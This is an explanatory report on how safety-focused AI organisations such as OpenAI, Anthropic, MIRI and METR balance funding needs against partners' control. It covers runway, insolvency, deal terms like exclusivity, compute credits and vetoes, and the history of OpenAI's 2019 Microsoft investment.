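# How safety-focused AI organisations weigh partnerships against financial collapse

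## What does it mean for a safety-focused AI organisation to run out of money?

A safety-focused AI organisation is a company or charity whose stated main purpose is to make advanced artificial intelligence safe or beneficial. Some live on donations. Others sell products and raise capital, and the most expensive to run depend on a handful of very large technology firms with their own commercial aims. A partnership is a long-term deal in which such a firm supplies money, computing power or customers in return for rights. The organisation's board must weigh the risk that a partner's interests may divert the work from its purpose against the risk that, without the deal, the organisation will close, shrink or fall behind.

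The choice between partnership and financial collapse differs with an organisation's size. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind all declared safety a concern when they began. The field also includes a much smaller group of evaluators, research charities and policy groups. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

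The two groups spend on very different scales. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it spent about $17 billion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that campaigns for an international halt to the race towards superintelligent AI, gave its donors a median projection of about $8 million in spending for all of 2026 (MIRI, 2025), which is roughly what Anthropic spends in two hours.

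Safety-focused organisations also spend their money on different things. A little over half of Anthropic's costs went on compute, meaning the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run models, while about two thirds of MIRI's budget pays people. Many employers compete for researchers, but few firms can supply compute on Anthropic's scale, and some of those few build rival models. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of a draft share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's largest commitments are to Google ($111.1 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). Resource dependence is the power that a supplier of something hard to replace gains over the organisation that needs it. The supplier is usually a cloud company for a frontier lab and a donor for a charity. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, for example, lists in *Funders* a single grant of $22.7 million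 in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

### Runway and insolvency

Runway is how long an organisation can operate before its cash runs out. The simplest estimate is cash in hand divided by how much spending exceeds income each month or year. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million, which would last fifteen months on an annual budget of $8 million with no new gifts. It aims to hold two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it set out to raise another $6 million.

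A charity's runway can grow or shrink by about two years within a few weeks. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. Then, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together these sums cover about two more years of spending at the projected rate, and about three fifths of the money came from Moskovitz.

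Runway also depends on which budget the board is considering. In late 2025 Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget of $4.1 million and about thirteen staff. Its *2025 Fundraiser* also set out an expansion budget of $5.1 million and sixteen staff, on which the same money would have run out a couple of months sooner.

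Calculating runway by dividing cash by burn rate can be badly misleading for a frontier lab. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so it needs large reserves or a steady flow of outside capital. Anthropic seems to be in the opposite position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. On those figures, the formula puts no limit on Anthropic's runway.

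But the formula leaves out spending commitments. Dina reported that the draft prospectus put Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% of it either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Mowshowitz puts the commitments in the later public filing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. It needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, as Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, and it could struggle to pay if growth slows.

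Insolvency is a legal condition, narrower than running out of money. The Charity Commission for England and Wales (2024) gives two tests for it in *What to do if your charitable company or CIO is insolvent*. An organisation may be insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due (the cash-flow test) or if its assets do not cover its liabilities (the balance-sheet test). Australia's charity regulator, the ACNC, notes in *Charities and insolvency* that an irregular or temporary shortage of cash does not necessarily make a charity insolvent.

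A large reported loss does not necessarily mean that an organisation is running out of money. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments, largely because the company had become more valuable.

### Three situations that people call "running out of money"

Financial collapse, in the literal sense, means that an organisation cannot pay its debts. Its board must then put creditors' interests ahead of the mission. The organisation may still survive. English law, for instance, allows a short pause on creditors' claims while trustees look for a rescue, and creditors may agree to take less or to wait.

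Far more often, at least among charities, an organisation can pay everyone it owes but cannot go on at its present size. MIRI scaled back, cutting its yearly spending from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and is still operating. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) found from tax filings that Redwood Research, a charity that tests safety methods, lived off its assets when its yearly revenue dropped from $10 million to $22,060. When an organisation shrinks, people lose their jobs and projects end, but it keeps its purpose and can choose what to drop.

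In the remaining situation, an organisation could carry on indefinitely but would fall behind its rivals. Evaluators face a version of this. METR took in $13.6 million in 2025 and spent $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile of the charity, so debt was unlikely to be a worry. But METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits to some degree whom it can recruit, given the "skyrocketing" pay that AI companies offer.

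A frontier lab that runs short of money usually risks falling behind rather than going bankrupt, because its rivals' spending determines how much it must spend to keep up. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion a year later. Holding spending at the earlier figure would not have bankrupted a lab, but it would have left the lab with weaker models to sell and study. OpenAI (2019) likewise said it was taking on investors because it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it did not mention unpaid debts.

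People inside such labs still tend to speak of survival, and the word affects their decisions about partnerships. An organisation's walk-away option, meaning what it can do if negotiations fail, determines how much it can demand. A deal that preserves even a third of the organisation's value to safety may be worth signing if the alternative is closure, but it looks poor if the alternative is a lab half the size with its purpose intact. A board that convinces itself it faces closure when it could continue as a smaller lab will give away too much, and a partner who hears it speak of survival will offer worse terms.

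A lab could reasonably reply that it can influence how the world builds AI only while it is at the frontier, so a smaller lab with older models would survive in name only. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, contains a similar commercial claim, that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Both claims may be right, but they concern influence or market position, and a board should argue for them on those terms, with evidence, before it treats falling behind as equivalent to collapse.

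Once a lab has signed large fixed commitments, falling behind competitors can make it insolvent. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. If these customers left for a better model, Anthropic would lose their income but still owe most of its compute bills. A lab that takes on such commitments to reach the frontier gives up some of its ability to operate on a smaller budget later, so it should consider whether keeping up is worth it before signing.

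### What a board can do

Seven responses are open in principle:

- take a partner, which can bring money or compute quickly and gives the partner rights in return;
- sell the organisation to a larger firm, which shifts the funding problem to the buyer along with final control;
- raise money from many investors or donors, which is slower but leaves no single one able to dictate terms;
- cut staff, projects or compute until income covers spending;
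- merge with a peer that has a similar purpose, and share the costs;
- seek public money, through grants, contracts or outright public ownership;
- wind down, which means a planned closure that pays debts and passes staff, data and remaining money to others.

Boards seldom discuss the last three in public, but they are plausible. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors then got little or nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. On public money, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both labs into government agencies if investors abandon them, and running their product work like the US national laboratories. No government has taken over a frontier lab.

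An organisation that is running out of money has fewer options the longer it waits, because it needs something to offer a merger partner and cash to wind down in an orderly way. The Charity Commission warns trustees of an insolvent charity that making grants or transferring assets to another charity while creditors are unpaid could break the rules on wrongful trading. A charity that waits until it is insolvent may therefore lose the chance to give its remaining money to a successor, which is the main attraction of closing early.

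Legal form also affects who can put money into an organisation and what they can expect back. A charity has no owners and must use its money for its stated public purposes, so it can accept gifts and loans but cannot sell shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. One example is Anthropic, whose stated purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI became a capped-profit company in 2019, which meant that investors could earn only up to a limit (100 times their stake for the first round), any excess belonged to a charity, and that charity's board controlled the company.

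### Mission drift

People's greatest fear about a partnership is mission drift, in which an organisation's conduct gradually moves away from its stated purpose. Because the change is gradual, no single decision need look like a betrayal to the people who make it. A purpose such as the long-term benefit of humanity is also so broad that people can claim nearly any conduct fits it, so an observer has to look for something more specific.

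Five kinds of evidence are at least partly available to outsiders. The first is spending, particularly the share of staff and compute that goes to safety work. The second is publications, including whether the organisation still publishes results that embarrass it or its partner. The third is staff, including who leaves and what they say when they do. The fourth is release decisions, such as whether a failed safety test ever delays a product. The fifth is changed commitments, which can be compared with what the organisation promised earlier.

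Signs of a lab's commitment to safety can mislead. Safety's share of the budget may fall while spending on it rises, if the total budget grows faster. A lab may publish less because its findings would help attackers. Researchers may leave for better pay. A lab may delay a release more because it is short of chips than because it is cautious.

Changed commitments seem the firmest of the five, and OpenAI is a good test. In 2019 it said that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence. It now has a large commercial business, and in February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described as a last resort. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, calls the advertisements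 a betrayal of a core promise. That goes a little far, since a last resort may eventually be used, and the 2019 statement described what OpenAI believed "today". Still, OpenAI plainly changed its conduct, as one would expect if it needed money. Whether it also abandoned its purpose depends on how it spends the money, which the advertisements alone don't show.

MIRI spent about two decades mainly on technical research, then turned to public advocacy and policy. Judged by its technical papers alone, it would seem to have collapsed. But MIRI announced the change and gave a reason that follows from its purpose. It had concluded that the race to build superintelligence was heading for disaster and that the world needed to stop it. No funder stood to gain commercially from the change.

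In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which was still in the courts that October. A refusal that loses a company business is better evidence against drift than a statement of values, because a company that had drifted would have had strong reason to give way. But this refusal is evidence only about limits on military use, and a lab could hold firm on weapons and still let commercial pressure shorten its safety testing.

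The case that an organisation has drifted from its purpose is strongest when several signs of drift appear together after the deal, the changes bring it closer to what the partner wants, and it gave no reason for them beforehand based on its purpose. Even then, if rival labs without such a partner changed in the same way over the same years, competition may explain the change better than the partnership does.

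## Which terms of a deal give a large partner control, and which limit it?

A large firm can gain considerable control over a smaller organisation without holding any votes in it. The usual explanation is resource dependence theory, from Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation's surroundings, especially whoever controls the resources it needs, explain more of its conduct than its leaders' wishes do. AcaWiki's summary of the book lists several sources of this power: how important the resource is, how few parties control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it.

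Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the evidence for the theory, explains that a resource is important if the organisation could not keep working without it, even if it is inexpensive. For example, an evaluator may pay nothing for early access to a lab's unreleased models, yet have little to do if the lab withdraws that access.

The core of the theory comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 described dependence as a relation between two parties, A and B. A's dependence on B is directly proportional to how much A wants what B controls, and inversely proportional to how easily A can get it elsewhere. The more A depends on B, the more power B has over A. Each party can depend on the other, so a lab whose models attract customers to its cloud supplier has some power over that supplier. A negotiation between them depends on which could more easily do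 without the other.

A lab can protect itself by using less of what the partner supplies, finding other suppliers, or making itself harder to replace. It can also use the contract to take away the supplier's discretion. A supplier that must deliver a fixed number of chips at a fixed price cannot threaten to withhold them while the contract lasts. The lab could instead give in to the partner's demands, but Nienhüser notes that this tends to invite more of them, because a partner that has succeeded once expects to succeed again. Resource dependence theory is less useful for explaining when organisations give in and when they resist. A board can use it to identify the sources of a partner's power, but not to predict how the partner will use that power.

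The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a similar idea in law. It distinguishes material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, although it had no right to appoint a director. It attributed this influence to Microsoft's funding, its supply of compute and its rights over OpenAI's technology. By then, new investors and looser exclusivity had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which helps to explain why the CMA did not find control. The case also shows the risk of taking companies' descriptions of their partnerships at face value, since OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and Microsoft later acknowledged that it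 had held such influence since 2019.

Much of what outsiders know about these partnership contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships, mostly as they stood in September 2024. The published version blacks out many details, often including which company wrote a document. It is good evidence of what large partners have asked for and obtained, but not of how common any one term is.

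### Shares, board seats and vetoes

Venture capital firms that invest in ordinary start-ups usually take board seats and preferred shares, according to Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Preferred shares can pay out before other shares and often carry vetoes over major decisions. Together, these firms often hold most of the votes, and a board they control can replace the chief executive, set the budget and sell the company. In one case that Fan and Nguyen cite, a single venture firm came to hold more than 65% of a start-up's stock.

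These rights can shift when a company is short of money. In a down round, a company sells new shares at a lower price than before. The new investors may insist that earlier investors convert their preferred shares to common ones and accept a smaller stake and a new board. A safety-focused company could lose a carefully chosen board in the same way.

Non-voting shares directly limit a partner's control, because they let it profit from the company's success without electing its directors. Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. But when the CMA reviewed Google's partnership with Anthropic in 2024, it found that Google also had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. That right was in a side letter, a private supplement to the main contracts, and the CMA learned of it only while looking into Amazon's deal with Anthropic. A right to be consulted doesn't let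 a partner make decisions, but managers may find its advice hard to ignore when it also supplies their compute.

Competition authorities have begun to pay more attention to small stakes. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 treat minority stakes that give no control as a possible source of harm to competition, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Such rules protect competition, and they would not help a lab whose partner pressed it to shorten its safety testing.

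A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote. Through the observer, the partner learns early what the lab is planning, what worries its directors and how much cash it has, and can use this when the contract comes up for renewal. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024 but said it would keep receiving information through regular meetings. A lab that grants a seat can reserve the right to exclude the observer when the board discusses the partner or its competitors.

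A veto over a sale or restructuring helps protect a partner's stake from being diluted or sold cheaply. It becomes far more valuable when the organisation needs rescuing, because any other rescuer then needs the partner's consent. The CMA's decision on OpenAI describes Microsoft's formal rights as mostly typical investor protections, but says that the way Microsoft may have used one of them during OpenAI's restructuring was consistent with a high degree of influence. A lab can limit such a veto by restricting it to deals that would reduce what the partner is owed, setting an expiry date, or agreeing in advance on a price for buying it back.

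### Exclusive supply and payment in compute

An exclusive cloud agreement bars a lab from buying compute elsewhere, so the lab can grow only as fast as its supplier allows. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. CMA officials concluded that control over compute let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to work with some companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 the two firms replaced much of the exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity. A right of first refusal restricts a lab less, but it still discourages competition, since a rival may see little point in preparing an offer when the existing supplier can take the contract.

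A lab can limit a partner's control by using several suppliers. Anthropic buys compute from both Google and Amazon, so neither firm could stop all of Anthropic's work by withdrawing. This protection is limited because both firms own part of Anthropic and build competing models. Fixed commitments to two suppliers also make it harder to cut spending than a flexible contract with one. A lab that has to accept exclusivity can at least ask for a clause that lets it buy elsewhere whenever the supplier fails to deliver enough compute.

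Some contracts also require parity: the partner's customers must get the lab's models as soon as the lab's own customers do, and on similar terms. FTC staff found at least one partnership in which the lab could not, in effect, release a new model through its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. A lab that wanted to see how a few thousand of its own users behaved with a model before releasing it more widely might first have to give it to a much larger distributor. The lab could ask for exceptions that allow trial releases and safety delays.

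Partners often pay in compute credits or in cash that the lab must spend with them, which the FTC calls "circular spending". According to public reports, Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it ran little risk, since it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the lab failed. The lab bears more of the risk because it permanently gives up shares in return for something it can't use to pay staff or rent chips from anyone else.

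Credits can also be worth less than their face value. Google publicly offered discounts of about 56% on some AI equipment to customers who committed for three years. A lab that accepted $100 million of credits at the full list price would get what such a customer could buy for about $44 million. Labs may do better, because FTC staff saw some discounts that were much larger than those cloud companies advertised. The contract should value credits at the lowest price the supplier offers anyone else. The lab also needs enough cash to cover its payroll.

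A lab that is free to leave a partner may still be unable to do so quickly. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can rent only through that company's cloud, and software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. When OpenAI first partnered with Microsoft, in July 2019, it agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff infer that it was still moving 17 months later, but their evidence is only one change to the public code for an old model, GPT-2, labelled "move to azure". OpenAI may have moved its important work long before that. Still, a board would be unwise to assume that its lab could switch clouds in a few weeks.

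A lab can reduce the problem by writing its software to run on more than one kind of chip and keeping some of its real work running with a second supplier, so that it knows it can move. This takes engineering time and probably reduces efficiency, since code that suits every chip rarely gets the best performance from any of them. Regulators can make switching a little easier. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* reports that Microsoft promised changes to help UK customers move their work between clouds, and that the CMA would review progress after six months. Easier switching is of limited use to a frontier lab if no other supplier has enough chips to spare.

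### Licences, revenue shares and inside information

A licence to a lab's models lets the partner build them into its own products or sell access to them. It also weakens the lab's bargaining position because, in Emerson's terms, the partner depends less on the lab when it can get what it wants elsewhere. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished overnight, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". FTC staff found that one cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and that at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

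Licences raise a safety problem that shares do not, because a partner with its own copy of a model can change the safeguards or sell the model for uses the lab would refuse. The licence can give the lab a right to refuse such uses, but this right is easier to enforce when the lab runs the model. On servers it controls, the lab can cut off a customer the same day. If the partner runs its own copy, the lab may have to sue, and a lab that is short of money may hesitate to sue the firm it depends on for funding.

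An expiry date limits a licence more reliably than a term that someone has to enforce against a reluctant partner while the licence is in force. Carve-outs also help, but a lab that needs money may give them up in negotiations. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology once excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after the two companies agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

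A revenue share gives the partner a fixed percentage of the lab's sales. Because it is taken from revenue rather than profit, it can turn a profit into a loss. A lab with $1 billion of revenue and $850 million of costs has $150 million left over. If it owes a partner 20% of revenue, the rate OpenAI pays Microsoft according to the same account, it loses $50 million and must raise money again, perhaps from the same partner. The partner also earns less whenever the lab delays a product, so it has a reason to press for speed. The lab can cap the total payments, end them on a set date, or exclude the period of any delay its safety staff request.

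Partners also learn a lot about the labs they fund. FTC staff found that contracts could require a lab to share its financial results, that one cloud company saw weekly revenue figures, and that some partnerships let engineers from one firm work inside the other. One company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. A partner that builds rival models can use what it learns to catch up, and a partner that knows the lab's cash balance can judge how long to hold out in a negotiation. A lab can limit financial reports to the partner's investment team and bar that team from sharing them with the people who negotiate cloud contracts, but it will struggle to check whether the team complies.

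### Conditions on the money

Investors often pay in stages, with each payment depending on a target. This protects them from putting everything into a failing company, but it also gives them new power over the lab every few months, since the lab has usually hired staff and rented compute on the assumption that the next payment will arrive. That power is greatest when the investor itself judges whether the lab has met the target. Payment in advance removes it. If the investor won't agree to that, the contract can set targets that an outsider can verify, preferably ones the lab can meet without releasing a model before it is ready.

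An investor can also make its money conditional on a change to the organisation's legal form. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in OpenAI depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting its cap on investors' returns. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, so SoftBank's deadline gave Microsoft more bargaining power. Charities and companies with unusual safeguards are most likely to face such conditions, because investors tend to see those safeguards as the obstacle. Before signing, a board should list everyone whose consent the condition requires and consider what each could demand as the deadline approaches. It can also arrange for the investment to shrink by a known amount if the restructuring fails, so that no one can threaten it with the loss of the whole investment.

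### Deals that hire the team and license the technology

A large firm can sometimes get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, including two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed to lend back some of the former staff for a time to provide technical help. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot.

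Other firms made similar deals that year, Google with Character.ai and Amazon with Adept, and such deals have since grown. Goodwin describes a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models, and hired its leaders. US law requires firms to notify the authorities before large purchases of voting shares or assets. It is unsettled whether a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers counts as buying assets, and firms generally do not report such deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had begun to examine whether firms were using them to avoid review. By the middle of the year no US authority had taken action against any of these deals.

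The CMA took a firmer view of the law, deciding that a team and its know-how could amount to a business because AI technology soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it. It found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models, but cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Inflection remained a separate company and still owned its technology, but it had lost nearly everyone who knew how to improve it.

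A deal in which the buyer hires the researchers without acquiring the company may be the most awkward kind for a safety-focused organisation, because most of its safeguards belong to the company. The charter, trustees and special share classes stay with whatever is left, while the researchers work under the buyer's rules. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer would at least acquire the company and the contracts that bind it.

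The board can't make people stay, but it still has some leverage. Besides the staff, Microsoft wanted a licence and a waiver of claims, and Inflection had to agree to both. A board in that position can ask for limits on how the buyer uses the technology, the right to publish the organisation's safety research, and enough money to continue the work elsewhere or close in an orderly way. It has to ask before the staff accept their offers, since the licence alone may be worth little to a buyer that already has the team.

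### A renewal with three months' runway

Suppose a lab spends $100 million a month, with $60 million going to compute and $40 million to staff and everything else. It earns $40 million a month, so it loses $60 million a month, and it has $180 million in cash left. Its main partner supplies 80% of its compute, or $48 million a month, and a second firm supplies the other $12 million. Half of the compute serves customers and half trains new models. The contract with the main partner is about to end.

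A lab is freest to cut its spending when a contract ends, because it no longer owes the partner a minimum payment. The lab may therefore be able to last longer than the three months it appears to have, and may not have to accept whatever the partner offers. The table shows monthly figures in millions of dollars, excluding severance pay.

| What happens | Income | Costs | Cash used | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
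| The lab carries on as before | 40 | 100 | 60 | 3 months |
| It stops training new models | 40 | 70 | 30 | 6 months |
| It also cuts staff and other costs by a quarter | 40 | 60 | 20 | 9 months |
| It makes both cuts, and the partner stops all supply | 16 | 42 | 26 | about 7 months |

In the last row, the lab has only its second supplier, which can handle 40% of its customers' use, so its income falls to $16 million. The real figures would probably be worse, because customers who lose service for a week may not return. Still, the lab would have about seven months to find another investor, merge or close properly. This walk-away option would do severe damage, but it is better than the collapse the partner may be counting on.

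Now suppose the partner offers $600 million, half of it in credits, in four quarterly payments of $150 million. In return it wants exclusivity and the right to stop paying if it is unhappy with progress. If the lab accepts and spends as before, it starts with $330 million and has $150 million left when the second payment falls due, enough for two and a half months. It has enough for two months before the third payment, one and a half before the fourth, and one at the end of the year. Each time a payment falls due, the lab is in a weaker bargaining position than it was at the renewal, and exclusivity has already made it give up the second supplier.

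A smaller deal could serve the lab better. Suppose it asks for $300 million in cash on signing, without exclusivity, and cuts its training spending by half and its staff and other costs by a quarter. It would then spend $35 million a month, and its $480 million would last nearly fourteen months. With the larger offer, its money would last thirteen months, and only if every payment arrived. The smaller deal would slow research for a year, and a lab that believes it must stay at the frontier may reasonably reject it for that reason.

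The partner has little reason to agree unless it would lose something by refusing. It would lose $48 million a month in sales, but if chips are scarce it could soon rent the chips to someone else. The lab's models probably give the lab more leverage. If the partner's licence to the models ends with the contract, its own customers will lose them on the same day, so the partner needs the renewal too. If the licence survives, the partner can keep selling the models while the lab runs out of cash. The lab agreed to the licence terms years earlier, in the first contract, when it was probably focused on the money.

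The lab should try to offer the partner money before control. Issuing non-voting shares or agreeing to a capped revenue share would make it poorer but leave it able to look for other partners. Exclusivity, a veto over rescue by anyone else and a permanent licence would each weaken its bargaining position at the next renewal. The lab should also use the time the deal gives it to move the rest of its customer-facing work to other suppliers, raising their share from $12 million to $30 million a month. After that, if the partner withdrew, the lab would have to stop training new models but could still serve all its customers.

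## Why did OpenAI take Microsoft's money, and did its safeguards hold?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donors could not pay for the research they wanted, and they turned to investors, of whom Microsoft was by far the largest. They tried to protect the mission by keeping the company under the control of the charity's board, which could dismiss the chief executive, and by capping what investors could earn.

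Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity. GeekWire journalists who reviewed more than 200 of the court documents caution that Musk's lawyers chose them to support his case. OpenAI has published its own selection in reply. The messages that Microsoft's executives sent one another at the time are probably the most trustworthy, since the executives had little reason to flatter either side.

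### How the donations fell short

OpenAI's first backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but the charity received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. Cloud companies also gave credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google.

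That was enough for the kind of lab the founders first had in mind. They believed progress would depend more on top researchers' ideas than on huge computing clusters. By 2017 they no longer thought so. That summer OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk asked Satya Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. One of Nadella's cloud executives replied that the cost made it "a non-starter". OpenAI went to Google instead.

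The founders also began to discuss a new structure. OpenAI says the options in the 2017 talks included a for-profit arm, a collaboration with an existing company and other kinds of restructuring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk told the court he had not opposed a for-profit arm, as long as its profits were limited and it closed once someone had worked out artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says Musk set up a for-profit company himself and walked away when he did not get majority ownership and full control.

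Altman testified that the founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Musk withheld his funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, helped cover salaries. A charity can therefore depend on one donor much as a company depends on one investor. In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. He left the board the next month, and in December he told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

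### Were the other options real?

OpenAI said it took investors because of the amount of money it needed. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash it had received from donors. Even the full $1 billion in pledges would have covered a tenth of that. Donations, at least from its donors at the time, could not have paid for a frontier lab.

OpenAI had around 100 staff in early 2019, and nothing in the released documents suggests that it was about to default on its debts. It might have had enough money to continue as a smaller research charity that published papers and left the largest models to others. The founders rejected that because they wanted a counterweight to Google, which in Musk's words had all the money, computers and talent. Wanting that influence may have been a good reason to take Microsoft's money, but it means OpenAI did so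 to avoid falling behind rather than to avoid closing.

A merger with Tesla would have made OpenAI part of a car maker and put it under Musk's control, which its other founders had just refused. Tesla also probably could not have supplied billions of dollars a year for research with no product. It was struggling to produce its Model 3 at the time, and Musk later said that it had come within about a month of bankruptcy.

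OpenAI eventually became a public benefit corporation, a legal form that was already available in 2017. Under that form, it would still have needed investors, but it could have offered them ordinary stock with no cap on returns. That might have attracted more investors and diluted Microsoft's influence. But adopting the form in 2019 would also have meant giving up most of what OpenAI was trying to protect.

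In early 2018, the founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency. Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Cryptocurrency prices then fell for most of the year, so a sale might have raised a large sum once but would have been a poor way to pay for compute in later years.

The most realistic alternative was probably a deal with more than one cloud company. Amazon had been OpenAI's first cloud provider, and Microsoft's executives feared that OpenAI would return to it. In early 2018 they were unimpressed by OpenAI's research. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", or interchangeable chips, but also worried that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Sherwood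 News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) concludes that Microsoft mainly wanted to keep OpenAI away from its competitor. Having a second possible bidder strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position, although nobody has shown that Amazon would have offered $1 billion.

### What Microsoft got for its first billion

By mid-2019 Microsoft had a better reason to invest. Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own models, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, was more promising than the other approaches.

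Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It also gained a veto, which attracted much less attention. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had supplied a majority of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it alone could give or withhold that consent.

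OpenAI could have avoided giving Microsoft a veto by capping any single investor's vote below half. But Microsoft might well have refused, because all the other investors together had put in less than $200 million. The veto had little value until six years later, when OpenAI needed to change its structure.

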